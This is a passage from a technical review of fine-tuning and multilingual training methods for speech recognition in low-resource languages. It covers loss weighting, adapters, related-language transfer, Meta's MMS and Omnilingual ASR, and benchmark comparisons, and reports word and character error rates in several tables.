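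The study tried two ways of setting the weight. One is a fixed schedule, which leaves the weight at 1 for the first 4,000 of 8,000 training steps and then raises it steadily, in one version from 2 to 5. The other adjusts the weight to the model's current performance. If *r* is the average loss on the low-resource language divided by the average loss on the others in the same batch of training examples, then

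$$w = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \alpha r < 1 \\ \max(\alpha, r) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with α set to 1.5. When the low-resource language has three times the loss of the others, its weight is 3. When the losses are equal the weight is 1.5, and it drops to 1 once the low-resource language has less than two thirds of the others' loss.

Piñeiro-Martín and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper small on 12 hours of Common Voice recordings in each of six languages. Galician was the low-resource language, and Spanish, Portuguese, French, German and English were the high-resource ones. In some runs they also doubled the Galician data by adding copies with noise and altered speed, pitch and volume. The table shows word error rates, with averages and gaps calculated from the paper's scores for each language.

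| Model | Galician | Average of the five high-resource languages | English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched Whisper small | 41.2% | 14.8% | 8.8% | 26.4 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 22.6% | 11.5% | 10.5% | 11.0 |
| With altered Galician copies | 21.8% | 11.3% | 10.3% | 10.5 |
| With copies and scheduled weights | 21.1% | 11.5% | 10.9% | 9.5 |
| With copies and adjusted weights | 21.6% | 11.2% | 10.1% | 10.4 |

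Plain fine-tuning produced most of the improvement, cutting the Galician error rate by 18.6 points. The best of the other methods cut it by another 1.5. The weights alone had an even smaller effect. With the same data, scheduled weights lowered the Galician error rate by 0.7 points and raised the average for high-resource languages by 0.3. Adjusted weights improved both by less than 0.2 points, which is very little on a test of an hour and a half per language.

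The paper reports no degradation for the high-resource languages when it compares the weighted model with plain fine-tuning. Compared with the untouched model, however, even the best version raises the English error rate from 8.8% to 10.1%, or 15% more errors. The average doesn't show this because French improved so much, from 30.4% to 15.9%. Whisper already handled French well, so a drop that large probably comes more from adapting to Common Voice than from learning French.

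Piñeiro-Martín and colleagues tested the high-resource languages on Common Voice, the collection they had trained on, but tested Galician on a different one. The Galician gain is more convincing because it carried over to new kinds of recordings. However, the model could have become worse at French or German in other settings without this showing in the results.

### Adapters

Instead of correcting the direction in which the weights move, one can leave most of them fixed. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a popular way to do this. It freezes a weight matrix *W* and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

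$$W' = W + BA$$

In Whisper-medium, each matrix in the attention layers has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, or 1,048,576 weights. With a rank of 32, *B* has 1,024 rows and 32 columns, and *A* has 32 rows and 1,024 columns. Together they contain 2 × 1,024 × 32 = 65,536 trainable numbers, one sixteenth as many as the full matrix. A decoder layer has eight such matrices, so an adapter on all of them has about 524,000 trainable numbers instead of 8.4 million. Training usually starts with *B* at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the original.

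DoRA, short for weight-decomposed low-rank adaptation, treats the length and the direction of each column of the matrix separately:

$$W' = m \cdot \frac{W + BA}{\lVert W + BA \rVert}$$

The denominator holds the length of each column, so the fraction has columns of length one, and *m* is a list of trainable lengths. For the same matrix in Whisper-medium, *m* adds 1,024 numbers to the 65,536. With LoRA, changing a column's direction usually changes its length too. DoRA can change either one separately, which is meant to make training more stable.

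An adapter's effect on English depends on when it is switched on. MMS has a separate adapter for each language, so training the one for Lingala can't affect English. If a single adapter stays on for every language, it also changes the matrices used for English. Its low rank limits the kinds of changes it can make but doesn't rule out harmful ones.

*Token Merging for Multilingual Speech Recognition* (Holyoak, 2026) is mainly about making the encoder faster, but it includes a side experiment on fine-tuning Whisper-medium. Holyoak trained a single DoRA adapter in the decoder for 2,000 steps on six languages, with 10% English added as replay, and tested it on 264 FLEURS recordings in each of 16 languages. The paper does not report the hours of training speech.

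| Language | Role in fine-tuning | WER before | WER after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingala | Trained | 83.2% | 52.2% |
| Javanese | Trained | 67.2% | 51.2% |
| Hausa | Trained | 88.8% | 75.3% |
| Maltese | Trained | 82.2% | 75.9% |
| Vietnamese | Trained | 14.3% | 14.1% |
| Tamil | Trained | 35.7% | 36.0% |
| English | Replay | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| French | None | 8.8% | 9.0% |
| German | None | 6.6% | 6.9% |
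| Spanish | None | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| Afrikaans | None | 45.1% | 44.8% |
| Welsh | None | 36.9% | 38.3% |
| Icelandic | None | 49.8% | 51.2% |
| Thai | None | 40.6% | 42.4% |
| Swahili | None | 51.7% | 54.2% |
| Kazakh | None | 53.4% | 57.2% |

The average error rate over the six trained languages fell from 61.9% to 50.8%, below the 54.1% of the untouched large-v3 model, which has twice as many parameters. Lingala improved by 31 points, but Vietnamese and Tamil hardly changed. The fine-tuned model still gets about half the words wrong in Lingala and three quarters in Hausa, so the transcripts are of little practical use.

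The average change across English, French, German and Spanish was only 0.02 points. Only English was in the training mix, but none of them changed by more than 0.3 points. If a test sentence has about 20 words, the change in German is about 15 words in the whole test, which could easily be chance. The adapter therefore barely affected the high-resource languages. A learning rate of 10⁻⁵, which is low for an adapter, may have helped.

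The six smaller languages outside the training mix fared worse. Their error rates rose by 1.77 points on average, and only Afrikaans improved. This is possibly because Whisper learned these languages from much less data, so changes to the shared weights more easily reduce its accuracy on them.

The gap narrowed less when these losses are counted. Between the six trained languages and the four high-resource ones, it shrank from about 56 points to 45. With the six untrained languages included in the low-resource average, it shrank from 48 to 43. Testing only the trained languages and English would miss these losses. Replaying some Kazakh and Swahili might have reduced them, but for a model that covers a hundred languages, replaying all of them is much more work than adding 10% English.

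### Adding a larger related language

In Holyoak's experiment, performance fell on Swahili but improved the most on Lingala, although both are Bantu languages. This seems surprising because related languages share many sounds and words, so training on one could help the other. Many developers rely on this benefit when they add recordings in a larger related language to a small language's training data.

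Amooie, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested bilingual fine-tuning on nine language pairs in *Improving low-resource ASR using bilingual fine-tuning with language identification*. They used XLS-R, a model pretrained on untranscribed speech in 128 languages. For each pair, they fine-tuned one model on the target language alone and another on an equal number of recordings in each language. Each target language had at most 3,000 recordings, totalling between 1.3 and 4.3 hours. Some of these languages, such as Finnish and Danish, have far more transcribed speech in other datasets, so the experiment partly simulates scarcity.

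Each training transcript began with a marker for its language, so the bilingual model had to identify the language as well as transcribe the speech. The last column shows how often it identified the language correctly.

| Target language (added language) | WER, target only | WER, both languages | Language identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frisian (Dutch) | 16.1% | 14.4% | 99.5% |
| Malayalam (Tamil) | 75.2% | 73.9% | 92.4% |
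| Serbian (Bulgarian) | 15.3% | 14.4% | 95.5% |
| Danish (Swedish) | 21.3% | 20.7% | 96.5% |
| Galician (Italian) | 10.8% | 10.4% | 99.5% |
| Slovak (Czech) | 25.2% | 25.5% | 85.7% |
| Slovenian (Polish) | 19.5% | 20.6% | 93.7% |
| Finnish (Estonian) | 25.4% | 26.5% | 80.0% |
| Ukrainian (Belarusian) | 27.9% | 29.4% | 90.9% |

Five target languages improved and four got worse, with an average gain of about 0.1 points across all nine. Amooie and colleagues repeated the training ten times with different data samples for five of the pairs. The gains for Frisian, Danish and Galician were statistically significant, but the losses for Slovak and Ukrainian were not, though the Ukrainian loss came close (p = 0.051). The other four pairs had only one run each, which makes differences of about a point hard to interpret, since the effect of adding Belarusian on Ukrainian had a standard deviation of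 2.1 points across runs.

Even the significant gains may come partly from longer training. Every model went through its training data 50 times, so the bilingual models, with twice as many recordings, also had twice as many updates. Amooie and colleagues chose this design so that both kinds of model would see each recording equally often and the monolingual model would not overfit.

The closeness of the two languages doesn't predict the gain. Slovak and Czech are the closest pair by the study's measure, which compares basic vocabulary, but Czech did not help Slovak. Frisian gained the most, although Frisian and Dutch are among the most distant pairs. Malayalam also improved slightly despite the difference in scripts. Zolkepli also finds only a weak effect of language family in a comparison of 50 languages.

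Language identification accuracy predicts the gain better. All four target languages identified with more than 95% accuracy improved, while four of the five below that level got worse. Across the 50 repeated runs, the correlation between identification accuracy and the benefit of the second language was 0.62.

Misidentifying the language probably leads to transcription errors because a model that mistakes Danish for Swedish tends to spell Danish words the Swedish way. In one run, the word error rate was 20.7% on Danish recordings that the model identified correctly and 59.7% on those it took for Swedish. For Slovak, the corresponding rates were 24.5% and 35.4%. But noisy or unusual recordings may be harder both to identify and to transcribe, so misidentification may not cause the whole difference.

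Amooie and colleagues checked this by training models that receive the correct language as an input. The Danish error rate fell from 22.2% to 20.4%, about the same as the earlier model's rate on recordings whose language it had identified correctly. This suggests that misidentification had caused nearly all the extra errors. The Slovak error rate fell only from 26.3% to 25.7%, still slightly above the 25.2% average for models trained on Slovak alone. In this single run, Czech data did not help with Slovak even when the model was given the correct language.

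The study reports error rates only for the target languages. It therefore can't show whether Dutch or Swedish lost anything.

### Dhivehi, with Sinhala and Turkish

A gain from adding a related language could come from the relatedness or simply from having more speech to train on. Separating the two effects requires an unrelated language as a control. *From Sinhala to Dhivehi* (Ilyas and Jayatilleke, 2026) used Turkish as the control in experiments on Dhivehi, the national language of the Maldives, with Sinhala as the related language. The study had only 37 hours of usable transcribed Dhivehi, while about 224 hours are available for Sinhala.

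Their recogniser is a CTC model, and they tested it with and without an external language model. This is a separate program that estimates how likely each word is after the four words before it. For each candidate transcript *h* of a recording *X*, the system calculates

$$\mathrm{Score}(h) = \log P_{\mathrm{CTC}}(h \mid X) + 0.5 \log P_{\mathrm{LM}}(h) + |h|$$

and outputs the candidate with the highest score. The last term is the length of the transcript, which offsets the language model's preference for short ones.

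| Training | WER with language model | CER with language model | WER without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhivehi only | 13.50% | 3.02% | 41.27% |
| Dhivehi and 60 hours of Sinhala | 13.26% | 3.08% | 42.09% |
| Dhivehi and 30 hours of Sinhala | 13.34% | 3.04% | 41.94% |
| Dhivehi and Turkish | 13.77% | 3.24% | 43.02% |
| Dhivehi and 60 hours of Sinhala, with language markers | 18.46% | 3.72% | 42.29% |
| Sinhala first, then Dhivehi | 15.15% | 3.48% | 43.55% |
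| Pretraining on Sinhala audio, then Dhivehi | 12.89% | 2.70% | 40.54% |

Mixing in transcribed Sinhala lowered the word error rate for Dhivehi by 0.24 points when the system used the language model, but slightly raised the character error rate. Without the language model, it raised the word error rate by 0.82 points. Amooie and colleagues saw larger differences than these between repeated runs of the same set-up, and Ilyas and Jayatilleke could run few repeats because they had limited computing power. It is therefore safest to conclude that adding the Sinhala made no clear difference to Dhivehi.

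Turkish did worse than Sinhala on every measure, by 0.5 points of WER with the language model and 0.9 without. Ilyas and Jayatilleke conclude that the gains from Sinhala come from its relationship to Dhivehi. The Turkish control suggests that a related language is a better choice than an unrelated one, but it covers only one unrelated language, and the difference is small. If Sinhala gave no gain over training on Dhivehi alone, there is also no such gain for the relationship to explain.

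Research on Turkic languages also supports transfer from related languages with more data. Mussakhojayeva, Dauletbek and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Speech Recognition for Turkic Languages*, found that adding related Turkic languages was more likely to reduce error rates than adding English or Russian. *Speech Recognition for Turkic Languages Using Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning from Kazakh* (2023) built 64 models to test transfer from Kazakh to nine other Turkic languages, with Indonesian, Japanese and Swedish for comparison. Most of the models that started from Kazakh beat models trained on the target language alone. Bashkir was an exception in an experiment by Bekarystankyzy and colleagues, described in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), where joint training on five Turkic languages with a common script helped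 only the other four.

The best Dhivehi result came from continued pretraining, in which the model trained on Sinhala audio without transcripts before fine-tuning on Dhivehi. This was the only method that improved on the baseline both with and without the language model. It required a different model, XLS-R, for which the study has no Dhivehi-only baseline, so some of the improvement may come from the change of model.

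Language markers seem to have raised the word error rate in this study from 13.26% to 18.46% when an external language model was used, but they made a difference of only 0.2 points without one. The pattern was similar in Sinhala, where the rate rose from 6.49% to 11.21% with the language model and stayed at about 23% without it. Ilyas and Jayatilleke suggest that the markers keep the fine-tuned model from sharing what it learns between the two languages, but these results make it more likely that the problem lies in how the markers interact with the external language model. The result doesn't contradict the finding of Amooie and colleagues that identifying the language correctly matters.

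The external language model had a far larger effect than any choice of training languages. It cut the word error rate by 24 to 29 points in every set-up, including the one with Turkish. For a team with a limited budget, building a good language model for Dhivehi would be a more obvious first step than collecting Sinhala recordings.

Ilyas and Jayatilleke also report a word error rate of 6.49% on Sinhala, the larger language, when the mix included 60 hours of it. This was slightly better than the 7.00% of a model trained on the same amount of Sinhala alone. Halving the Sinhala data raised the mixed model's error rate on Sinhala to 8.35% without helping Dhivehi, whose error rate changed by less than 0.1 points.

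## Omnilingual ASR: more data and rebalancing across 1,600 languages

Fine-tuning on a few languages helps only those languages. Meta has instead built speech recognisers that cover more than a thousand languages from the start. It released the first, Massively Multilingual Speech (MMS), in 2023 and its successor, Omnilingual ASR, in November 2025. Both use new sources of recordings and a sampling rule that gives languages with less data a larger share of the training.

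### MMS and its adapters

Few languages have much transcribed speech online, but many have a recorded New Testament. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* describes how Meta's team collected these readings in 1,107 languages and used an alignment program to match each verse to its audio. This produced about 40 hours of transcribed speech per language. Most of the recordings have a single speaker, often a man, and for 38% of the languages the only recordings have background music.

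To measure how much this narrowness reduces accuracy, the team trained some recognisers on ten hours of New Testament readings and others on ten hours of Common Voice, then tested both on FLEURS. Over 18 languages, the character error rate (CER) averaged 12.2% with the New Testament and 9.3% with Common Voice. The readings are a usable substitute for more varied speech, but they produce less accurate recognisers.

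When the team increased the number of languages sharing one set of weights from 61 to 1,107, the average CER on the original 61 rose by 5.1 points on FLEURS, mainly because the model confused languages with each other. Giving each language its own adapter reduced the rise to 0.4 points. The adapter compresses the output of each encoder layer to 16 numbers and expands it again, which takes about 2 million weights per language in a model of 965 million. The team trained the shared weights on all the languages first, then froze them and trained each language's adapter and output layer separately.

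Other developers can add more languages in the same way. *TalTech Systems for the Interspeech 2025 ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge* (2025) trained new MMS adapters for Sinhala, Southern Thai, Highland Totonac and several other languages.

The finished MMS model had a CER of 5% or less in 96% of the 1,107 languages. However, the test recordings were also New Testament readings, often by the same speaker as in the training data, so the figure is weak evidence of how well MMS transcribes other speakers and topics.

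### More speech and a second decoder

For Omnilingual ASR, Meta pretrained the encoder on 4.3 million hours of untranscribed speech, nearly nine times as much as for MMS. The method, wav2vec 2.0, hides stretches of a recording and trains the encoder to identify the missing sound at each hidden step *t*. The candidates are the true sound, *q*ₜ, and 100 others from elsewhere in the same recording. With *c*ₜ for the encoder's output and sim for cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, the loss is

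$$-\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, q_t))}{\sum_{\tilde q} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, \tilde q))}$$

where the sum runs over all 101 candidates. The loss falls as the output moves closer to the true sound and further from the others.

Pretraining on so many languages seems to make the model slightly less accurate on the largest ones. *Omnilingual ASR* compares its encoder with XLS-R, which covers 128 languages, after fine-tuning both on the same transcribed data. With about 300 million weights each, Omnilingual's encoder had a CER of 26.4% on Meta's new recordings of mostly low-resource languages, against 30.3% for XLS-R. On the eight European languages of Multilingual LibriSpeech (MLS), it was slightly worse, at 4.1% against 3.7%. The gap on MLS shrank to 0.2 points between the versions with about a billion weights. Meta's 7-billion-weight encoder reached 2.5%, better than any version of XLS-R,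 so a larger model evidently has more capacity for both groups of languages.

The transcribed data covers about 1,690 languages. The reported total is 120,710 hours, although the listed parts add up to about 177,700. The data includes the MMS recordings, public collections such as Common Voice, and 3,350 hours that Meta commissioned in 348 languages. For each commissioned language, Meta aimed to record ten native speakers for an hour each. They responded freely to questions such as whether it is better to have a few close friends or many acquaintances.

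Transcribing this speech was difficult. Some speakers were not comfortable writing their language, and some devices did not support its script, so typists often produced the transcripts, sometimes from handwritten notes. Spelling was often inconsistent. Meta also asked speakers to check samples from 206 of the languages and found wrong language labels in 20 of them.

Omnilingual ASR comes with two kinds of decoder: a CTC output layer with a vocabulary of 9,812 characters, and a network with 1.2 billion weights that generates the transcript one character at a time. Meta calls the version with the second decoder LLM-ASR because that decoder has the same design as a large language model. With the largest encoder, LLM-ASR had a CER of 6.4% on 76 Common Voice languages, compared with 13.8% for CTC.

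Much of that difference arises because the CTC models often write low-resource languages in the wrong script, while users of LLM-ASR can specify the language and script in advance. In a separate experiment, specifying them lowered LLM-ASR's CER on Common Voice from 11.8% to 7.9%.

### The gap that remains

The largest LLM-ASR model, 7B-LLM, has a mean CER of 3.1% in the 249 languages with more than 50 hours of transcribed training speech. In the 546 languages with less than 10 hours, the mean is 18.0%, a gap of 14.9 points. The CER is below 10% in 236 of the 249 high-resource languages (95%) but in only 195 of the 546 low-resource ones (36%).

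Another 881 languages fall between these groups, with 10 to 50 hours each, and 841 of them (95%) also have a CER below 10%. The sharp drop in accuracy below ten hours is probably due partly to differences in the recordings. The New Testament collection has about 40 hours per language, which puts most of its languages in the middle group, where the test recordings are clear readings, often in a familiar voice. The commissioned collection has just under ten hours per language, so many of its languages are in the low-resource group, where the tests use spontaneous speech. The team warns against comparing error rates between these collections.

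Background noise alone is a less likely explanation. The team sorted test recordings by estimated noise and found that errors rose sharply only in the noisiest few percent, and that no group of languages was noticeably more sensitive to noise than the others.

### How upsampling works

Suppose a training program picks recordings at random from all the available data. A language with 1,000 hours will then turn up 100 times as often as one with 10 hours. Upsampling increases the smaller language's share by repeating its recordings. In the formula that Meta used for both systems, the probability of picking language *l* is

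$$p_l \propto \left(\frac{n_l}{N}\right)^{\beta}$$

where *n*ₗ is the hours of speech in that language and *N* is the total. At β = 1, each language gets a share proportional to its data. At β = 0, all languages get the same share.

The table shows this calculation for one language with 1,000 hours of audio and one with 10. It assumes a training run of 1,010 hours of audio, enough to use every recording once at β = 1.

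| β | Ratio of the two languages | Share of the smaller | Average uses of each recording in the smaller | Average uses of each recording in the larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 : 1 | 1.0% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 10 : 1 | 9.1% | 9.2 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 3.2 : 1 | 24.0% | 24 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 1 : 1 | 50.0% | 51 | 0.51 |

Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 gives the smaller language nine times as much training and reduces the larger one's by only 8%. Lowering β to 0 halves the larger language's training. The benefit to the smaller one is also likely to diminish, because training on the same ten hours 51 times adds no new voices or words.

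Omnilingual ASR applies the formula twice, with one β for choosing a collection of recordings and another for choosing a language within it. Even with both set to zero, languages get unequal amounts of training, because each collection gets the same share regardless of how many languages it contains. MLS has eight languages and the New Testament readings have over a thousand, so a language in MLS gets over 100 times as much training from that collection as a language in the New Testament readings gets from those.

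### What upsampling gained and cost

The team trained a one-billion-parameter CTC model with seven combinations of the two values, four of which are in the table. Figures are CERs in percent, except the gap, which is in percentage points. Babel consists of telephone conversations in African and Asian languages.

| β for collections, for languages | Low-resource | High-resource | Gap | MLS | Common Voice | Babel | Commissioned speech |
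|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 (no upsampling) | 26.4 | 6.75 | 19.7 | 3.20 | 21.3 | 28.7 | 29.3 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 23.4 | 6.54 | 16.9 | 3.26 | 17.1 | 25.7 | 26.2 |
| 0.5, 0.25 (chosen) | 23.1 | 6.54 | 16.6 | 3.32 | 16.4 | 25.4 | 26.1 |
| 0, 0 (uniform) | 21.1 | 6.28 | 14.9 | 3.86 | 17.7 | 27.6 | 24.1 |

Uniform sampling lowered the CER by 5.3 points in low-resource languages and by 0.5 in high-resource ones, so the gap shrank by nearly five points without making high-resource languages worse on average. But this high-resource group is unusually broad. On the eight European languages of MLS, the CER rose from 3.20% to 3.86%, a relative increase of 21%. With the chosen sampling setting, the increase was only 4%.

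The team chose 0.5 and 0.25 because they gave the best average over the collections, 14.45% against 14.55% for uniform sampling. They also did better on Common Voice and Babel, which have noisier and more varied recordings. Averages over languages depend heavily on the New Testament readings, because that collection covers so many languages, and the team did not want to tune the model to such a narrow type of speech.

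Another experiment supports this concern. A model trained only on the New Testament readings had a CER of 35.7% on FLEURS, compared with 12.0% for a model trained on all the collections. The New Testament model had trained on every language in the test, so the difference must come from the type and amount of speech.

Still, the milder setting is not clearly better. It was ahead by only a tenth of a point, and it did two points worse on low-resource languages. Uniform sampling also did best on the commissioned recordings, which contain spontaneous speech in mostly low-resource languages, so its advantage was not limited to Bible readings. Uniform sampling would be reasonable for a developer who cares most about those languages and can accept a small loss in European ones.

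### What the new recordings added

Upsampling can only repeat the speech a developer already has. To measure how much the newly collected speech helped, the team trained the 7B-LLM model with and without the commissioned recordings and the new Common Voice recordings that Meta had helped fund.

| Languages | CER without the new recordings | CER with them |
|---|---|---|
| New to the training data | 47.0% | 22.6% |
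| Already in other collections (13 languages) | 39.5% | 11.5% |

Real recordings made far more difference than any setting of β. The second row is perhaps more surprising, because the model without the new recordings did only slightly better on these 13 languages than on languages for which it had no transcripts, even though it had trained on transcribed speech in all 13. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different languages, but it suggests that training on a language is of limited use if the recordings are unlike the speech people want transcribed.

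Because the tests came from the same new collections, some of the improvement reflects a better match to their recording conditions and spelling. The gain on other kinds of speech could be smaller.

### Models for a single language

A model for 1,600 languages may also be a good starting point for a single-language model. The team tested this on 11 languages, each with 5 to 10 hours of training speech. They fine-tuned separate CTC models for each language at three sizes, starting some from the pretrained encoder and others from the finished multilingual CTC model.

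The table shows CERs for the smallest model size (about 300 million weights) before and after fine-tuning from the multilingual model. The next column gives the best result at any size. In every language, that result came from a 3-billion-weight model that started from the pretrained encoder.

| Language | Hours | Small multilingual model | Small model, fine-tuned | Best fine-tuned model | 7B-LLM, all languages |
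|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puno Quechua | 9.9 | 4.5% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Upper Sorbian | 9.1 | 10.4% | 2.9% | 1.8% | 4.1% |
| Asturian | 8.1 | 10.9% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| Central Kurdish | 9.1 | 15.3% | 5.8% | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| Dhivehi | 7.6 | 19.2% | 5.5% | 4.6% | 5.6% |
| Võro | 9.5 | 16.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 4.0% |
| Luxembourgish | 8.5 | 19.7% | 9.9% | 7.1% | 6.1% |
| Aja | 9.5 | 22.0% | 8.1% | 7.9% | 7.5% |
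| Nigerian Fulfulde | 6.5 | 23.7% | 16.4% | 14.4% | 26.8% |
| Ahlon | 7.2 | 44.3% | 18.8% | 15.3% | 24.3% |
| Eloyi | 7.6 | 33.5% | 32.5% | 29.1% | 38.9% |

Fine-tuning the small model cut its average CER across the 11 languages from 20.0% to 10.3%, below the 11.7% average of the 7B-LLM model, which has more than twenty times as many weights. This helps people who need a recogniser for one language, since the small model can run on modest hardware. Training it took only an hour but required 32 graphics processors.

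Three languages stayed well above 10%. Eloyi, spoken in Nigeria, hardly improved at the smallest size. A shortage of hours can't fully explain this, because Dhivehi reached 4.6% with the same 7.6 hours. Inconsistent transcripts or difficult recordings could explain the difference, but the team did not investigate these cases.

Forgetting does not matter in a model for a single language, and the team did not test for it. It does matter when one model has to serve several languages. *WaxalNet* fine-tuned the smallest LLM-ASR model on 18 African languages at a time and tested it on a 19th, which the original model already covered. In seven such tests, the word error rate (WER) on the omitted language rose by 6 to 47 points. The largest rise was for Malagasy, from 28.5% to 75.5%.

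A single model that the *WaxalNet* team trained on all 19 languages was only one point worse on average than 19 separate models. Combining languages therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, as long as each one stayed in the training data. The average excludes the other languages that Omnilingual ASR supports, whose accuracy probably fell.

### Recognising a language from a few examples

The 1,600 languages leave out thousands of others. Meta announced *Omnilingual ASR* as a system that people could extend to their own language with just a few samples. The user gives a special version of LLM-ASR several recordings with transcripts, followed by the recording to transcribe. The model's weights don't change, so adding a language this way cannot make it worse at the others.

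The model learns to use such examples during its original training. Each training item contains several recordings with their transcripts and one more recording for the model to transcribe, all in the same language. After training on many languages this way, the model can often do the same in a language that was not in the training data.

To test this, the team removed 32 languages from the transcribed data. The table shows average CERs for those languages and for the remaining ones.

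| Model | 32 unseen languages | New Testament | Commissioned speech | MLS | FLEURS | Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC, no examples | 26.3% | 4.2% | 23.1% | 2.7% | 8.5% | 15.4% |
| LLM-ASR, no examples | 31.0% | 2.9% | 20.3% | 2.7% | 7.6% | 15.5% |
| LLM-ASR, 5 examples | 17.6% | 3.7% | 21.9% | 2.9% | 7.1% | 8.7% |
| LLM-ASR, 10 examples | 14.4% | 4.3% | 23.2% | 3.1% | 8.3% | 10.3% |

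With ten examples, the CER on unseen languages was 14.4%, compared with 26.3% for the better of the two ordinary models. The examples seem to help especially with spelling. German was one of the unseen languages, and the ordinary LLM-ASR model wrote "vas komt als nekstes" for "was kommt als nächstes" ("what comes next"). With examples, the model made only one mistake, a missing "m".

On languages already in the training data, the version with ten examples had a CER 1.4 points higher than ordinary LLM-ASR on the New Testament readings, 2.9 points higher on the commissioned speech and 0.4 points higher on MLS. It did better on Common Voice because the examples show which script to use. Meta released the few-example model separately, so speakers of a supported language can avoid these losses by using the ordinary one.

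The 32 languages were probably easier than most languages that still lack a recogniser. Half were high-resource, and the encoder's pretraining data probably included untranscribed speech in many of them. Without examples, LLM-ASR had a CER of 31.0% on this set, compared with 47.0% on the new languages in the experiment with the commissioned recordings.

Better examples help somewhat. In a second test, with a different set of 32 languages and five examples, the team chose examples similar in meaning to the target recording. This lowered the CER on the New Testament readings from 17.9% to 15.9%. When the team supplied the target recording and its correct transcript as all five examples, the CER was still 11.6%, so the model could not reliably reproduce the spelling even when given the correct transcript.

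*WaxalNet* compared the few-example model with ordinary fine-tuning on spontaneous speech in seven African languages. With ten examples, the model's WER was 6 to 37 points higher (19.4 on average) than a much smaller model fine-tuned on the language. But the fine-tuned models were trained on at least 25 hours of transcribed speech, so they are not a realistic alternative for a community that has only ten sentences.

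### Independent tests

Several groups tested Omnilingual ASR on African languages in 2026. *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi et al., 2026), which compared 52 recognisers on 39 languages, reported the most favourable results. Omnilingual's 7B-LLM model came first, with a median CER of 9% and a median WER of 34%, compared with 16% and 52% for the main MMS model. Omnilingual's smallest CTC model was nearly as accurate as the main MMS model, with a third of the weights and twice the speed.

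These results probably overstate Omnilingual ASR's accuracy, because all six collections in the benchmark come from sources that Meta also used for training. Most of the collections have separate test recordings, which limits this bias, but NaijaVoices, which supplies 29% of the test clips, does not. Muchai and colleagues took their own sample from it, so some of those clips may have been in Omnilingual's training data. They also warn that the scores are better for ranking models than for predicting accuracy on new speech.

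*WaxalNet*, which tests spontaneous speech, found no overall advantage for 7B-LLM over MMS. Both models averaged a WER of 47.8% on the 16 languages that both support, and MMS did better on six of them. On the read sentences of FLEURS, 7B-LLM averaged 31.4% over six languages, against 36.8% for MMS. Meta had trained both models on FLEURS, which may have helped them there. Across all 19 languages in *WaxalNet*, 7B-LLM averaged 52.3%, from 21.8% in Malagasy to 85.2% in Wolaytta, although all 19 were in its training data.

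Meta released improved versions of its models in December 2025, according to its software package's page, *Omnilingual ASR Modeling Library*. *AfriVox-v2* (2026) tested the new CTC models on African speech recorded in everyday conditions. The smallest model had an average WER of 39.2% and the largest 32.2%, but a competing system, Sahara-v2, reached 23.8%.

Model size mattered less in a test on Bambara, a major language of Mali. *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (Diallo, Diarra et al., 2026) tested models on a one-hour studio recording of one man reading the Malian constitution. The 7B-LLM model had a WER of 62.6%, slightly worse than MMS at 61.1%. A model with only 114 million weights, fine-tuned for Bambara, reached 48.3%.

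The CERs were much closer, at 15.1% for 7B-LLM and 14.8% for the small Bambara model. Many of the word errors in this test come from compounds that a recogniser splits in two, as Diallo and colleagues show with examples.

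## Fifty languages and 24 models: what fine-tuning gained and what it cost

Most of the experiments described so far fine-tuned one model or one family of models, and few tested the high-resource languages afterwards. Zolkepli's comparison, published in November 2026, scores 28 multilingual recognisers, as released by their developers, on 50 low-resource languages. Zolkepli then fine-tuned 23 of these models, plus an encoder that needs an added output layer to transcribe, and tested 20 of the fine-tuned models on English, Spanish, French and German.

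### The experiment

"Low-resource" here means scarce in one large public collection of speech, which has from 262 recordings of Goan Konkani to about 58,000 of Kasem, a language of Ghana and Burkina Faso. A few of the 50 languages would not count as low-resource elsewhere. Whisper's training data, for example, contains over 1,000 hours of Finnish.

Zolkepli trained on at most 1,000 clips per language, which came to 82 hours in all, or an average of 98 minutes per language. The test set has another 25 clips per language, and the main score is the macro average of the character error rate (CER) over all 50 languages. Zolkepli trained each model on all the languages together, scored it on separate development clips after every epoch (one pass through the training data), and kept the best-scoring version. The training data contained no English, Spanish, French or German, so there was no replay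 to protect those languages.

Some models needed additions before they could handle all 50 languages. Whisper got new language tokens for the 33 languages that lacked one. Parakeet, a recogniser from NVIDIA, needed 746 extra characters because its vocabulary comes from only 25 languages. Parakeet is a transducer, which processes audio frame by frame, like a CTC model, but also uses the text it has already produced. Other models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR, pass the encoder's output to a language model, whose instructions include the name of the spoken language.

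### Before and after

The table shows macro averages for six of the models, in percent.

| Model | Decoder | CER before | CER after | WER before | WER after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omnilingual ASR, CTC 7B | CTC | 29.7 | 9.5 | 59.2 | 35.2 |
| MMS | CTC | 30.6 | 11.0 | 62.9 | 39.3 |
| Whisper large-v3 | Encoder-decoder | 50.3 | 13.5 | 83.7 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | Language model | 60.9 | 18.2 | 94.2 | 51.9 |
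| Gemma 4 12B | Language model | 72.9 | 19.8 | 96.4 | 51.8 |
| Nemotron 3.5 streaming | Transducer | 68.7 | 35.9 | 92.2 | 78.2 |

All six models improved, with CER falling by 16.6 to 53.1 points. Omnilingual's one-billion-weight CTC model, which already had a CER of 28.5%, improved least, and Gemma 4 12B, which started with the worst score, improved most. When Zolkepli retrained five of the models from different random seeds, their scores changed by at most 0.4 points.

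CTC models did best, with a median CER of 12.0% in the main runs, and transducers did worst, with 28.4%. This doesn't prove that CTC is the better design, because the CTC models were also pretrained on the most languages. The transducers did particularly badly outside the Latin script, where most of their new characters were.

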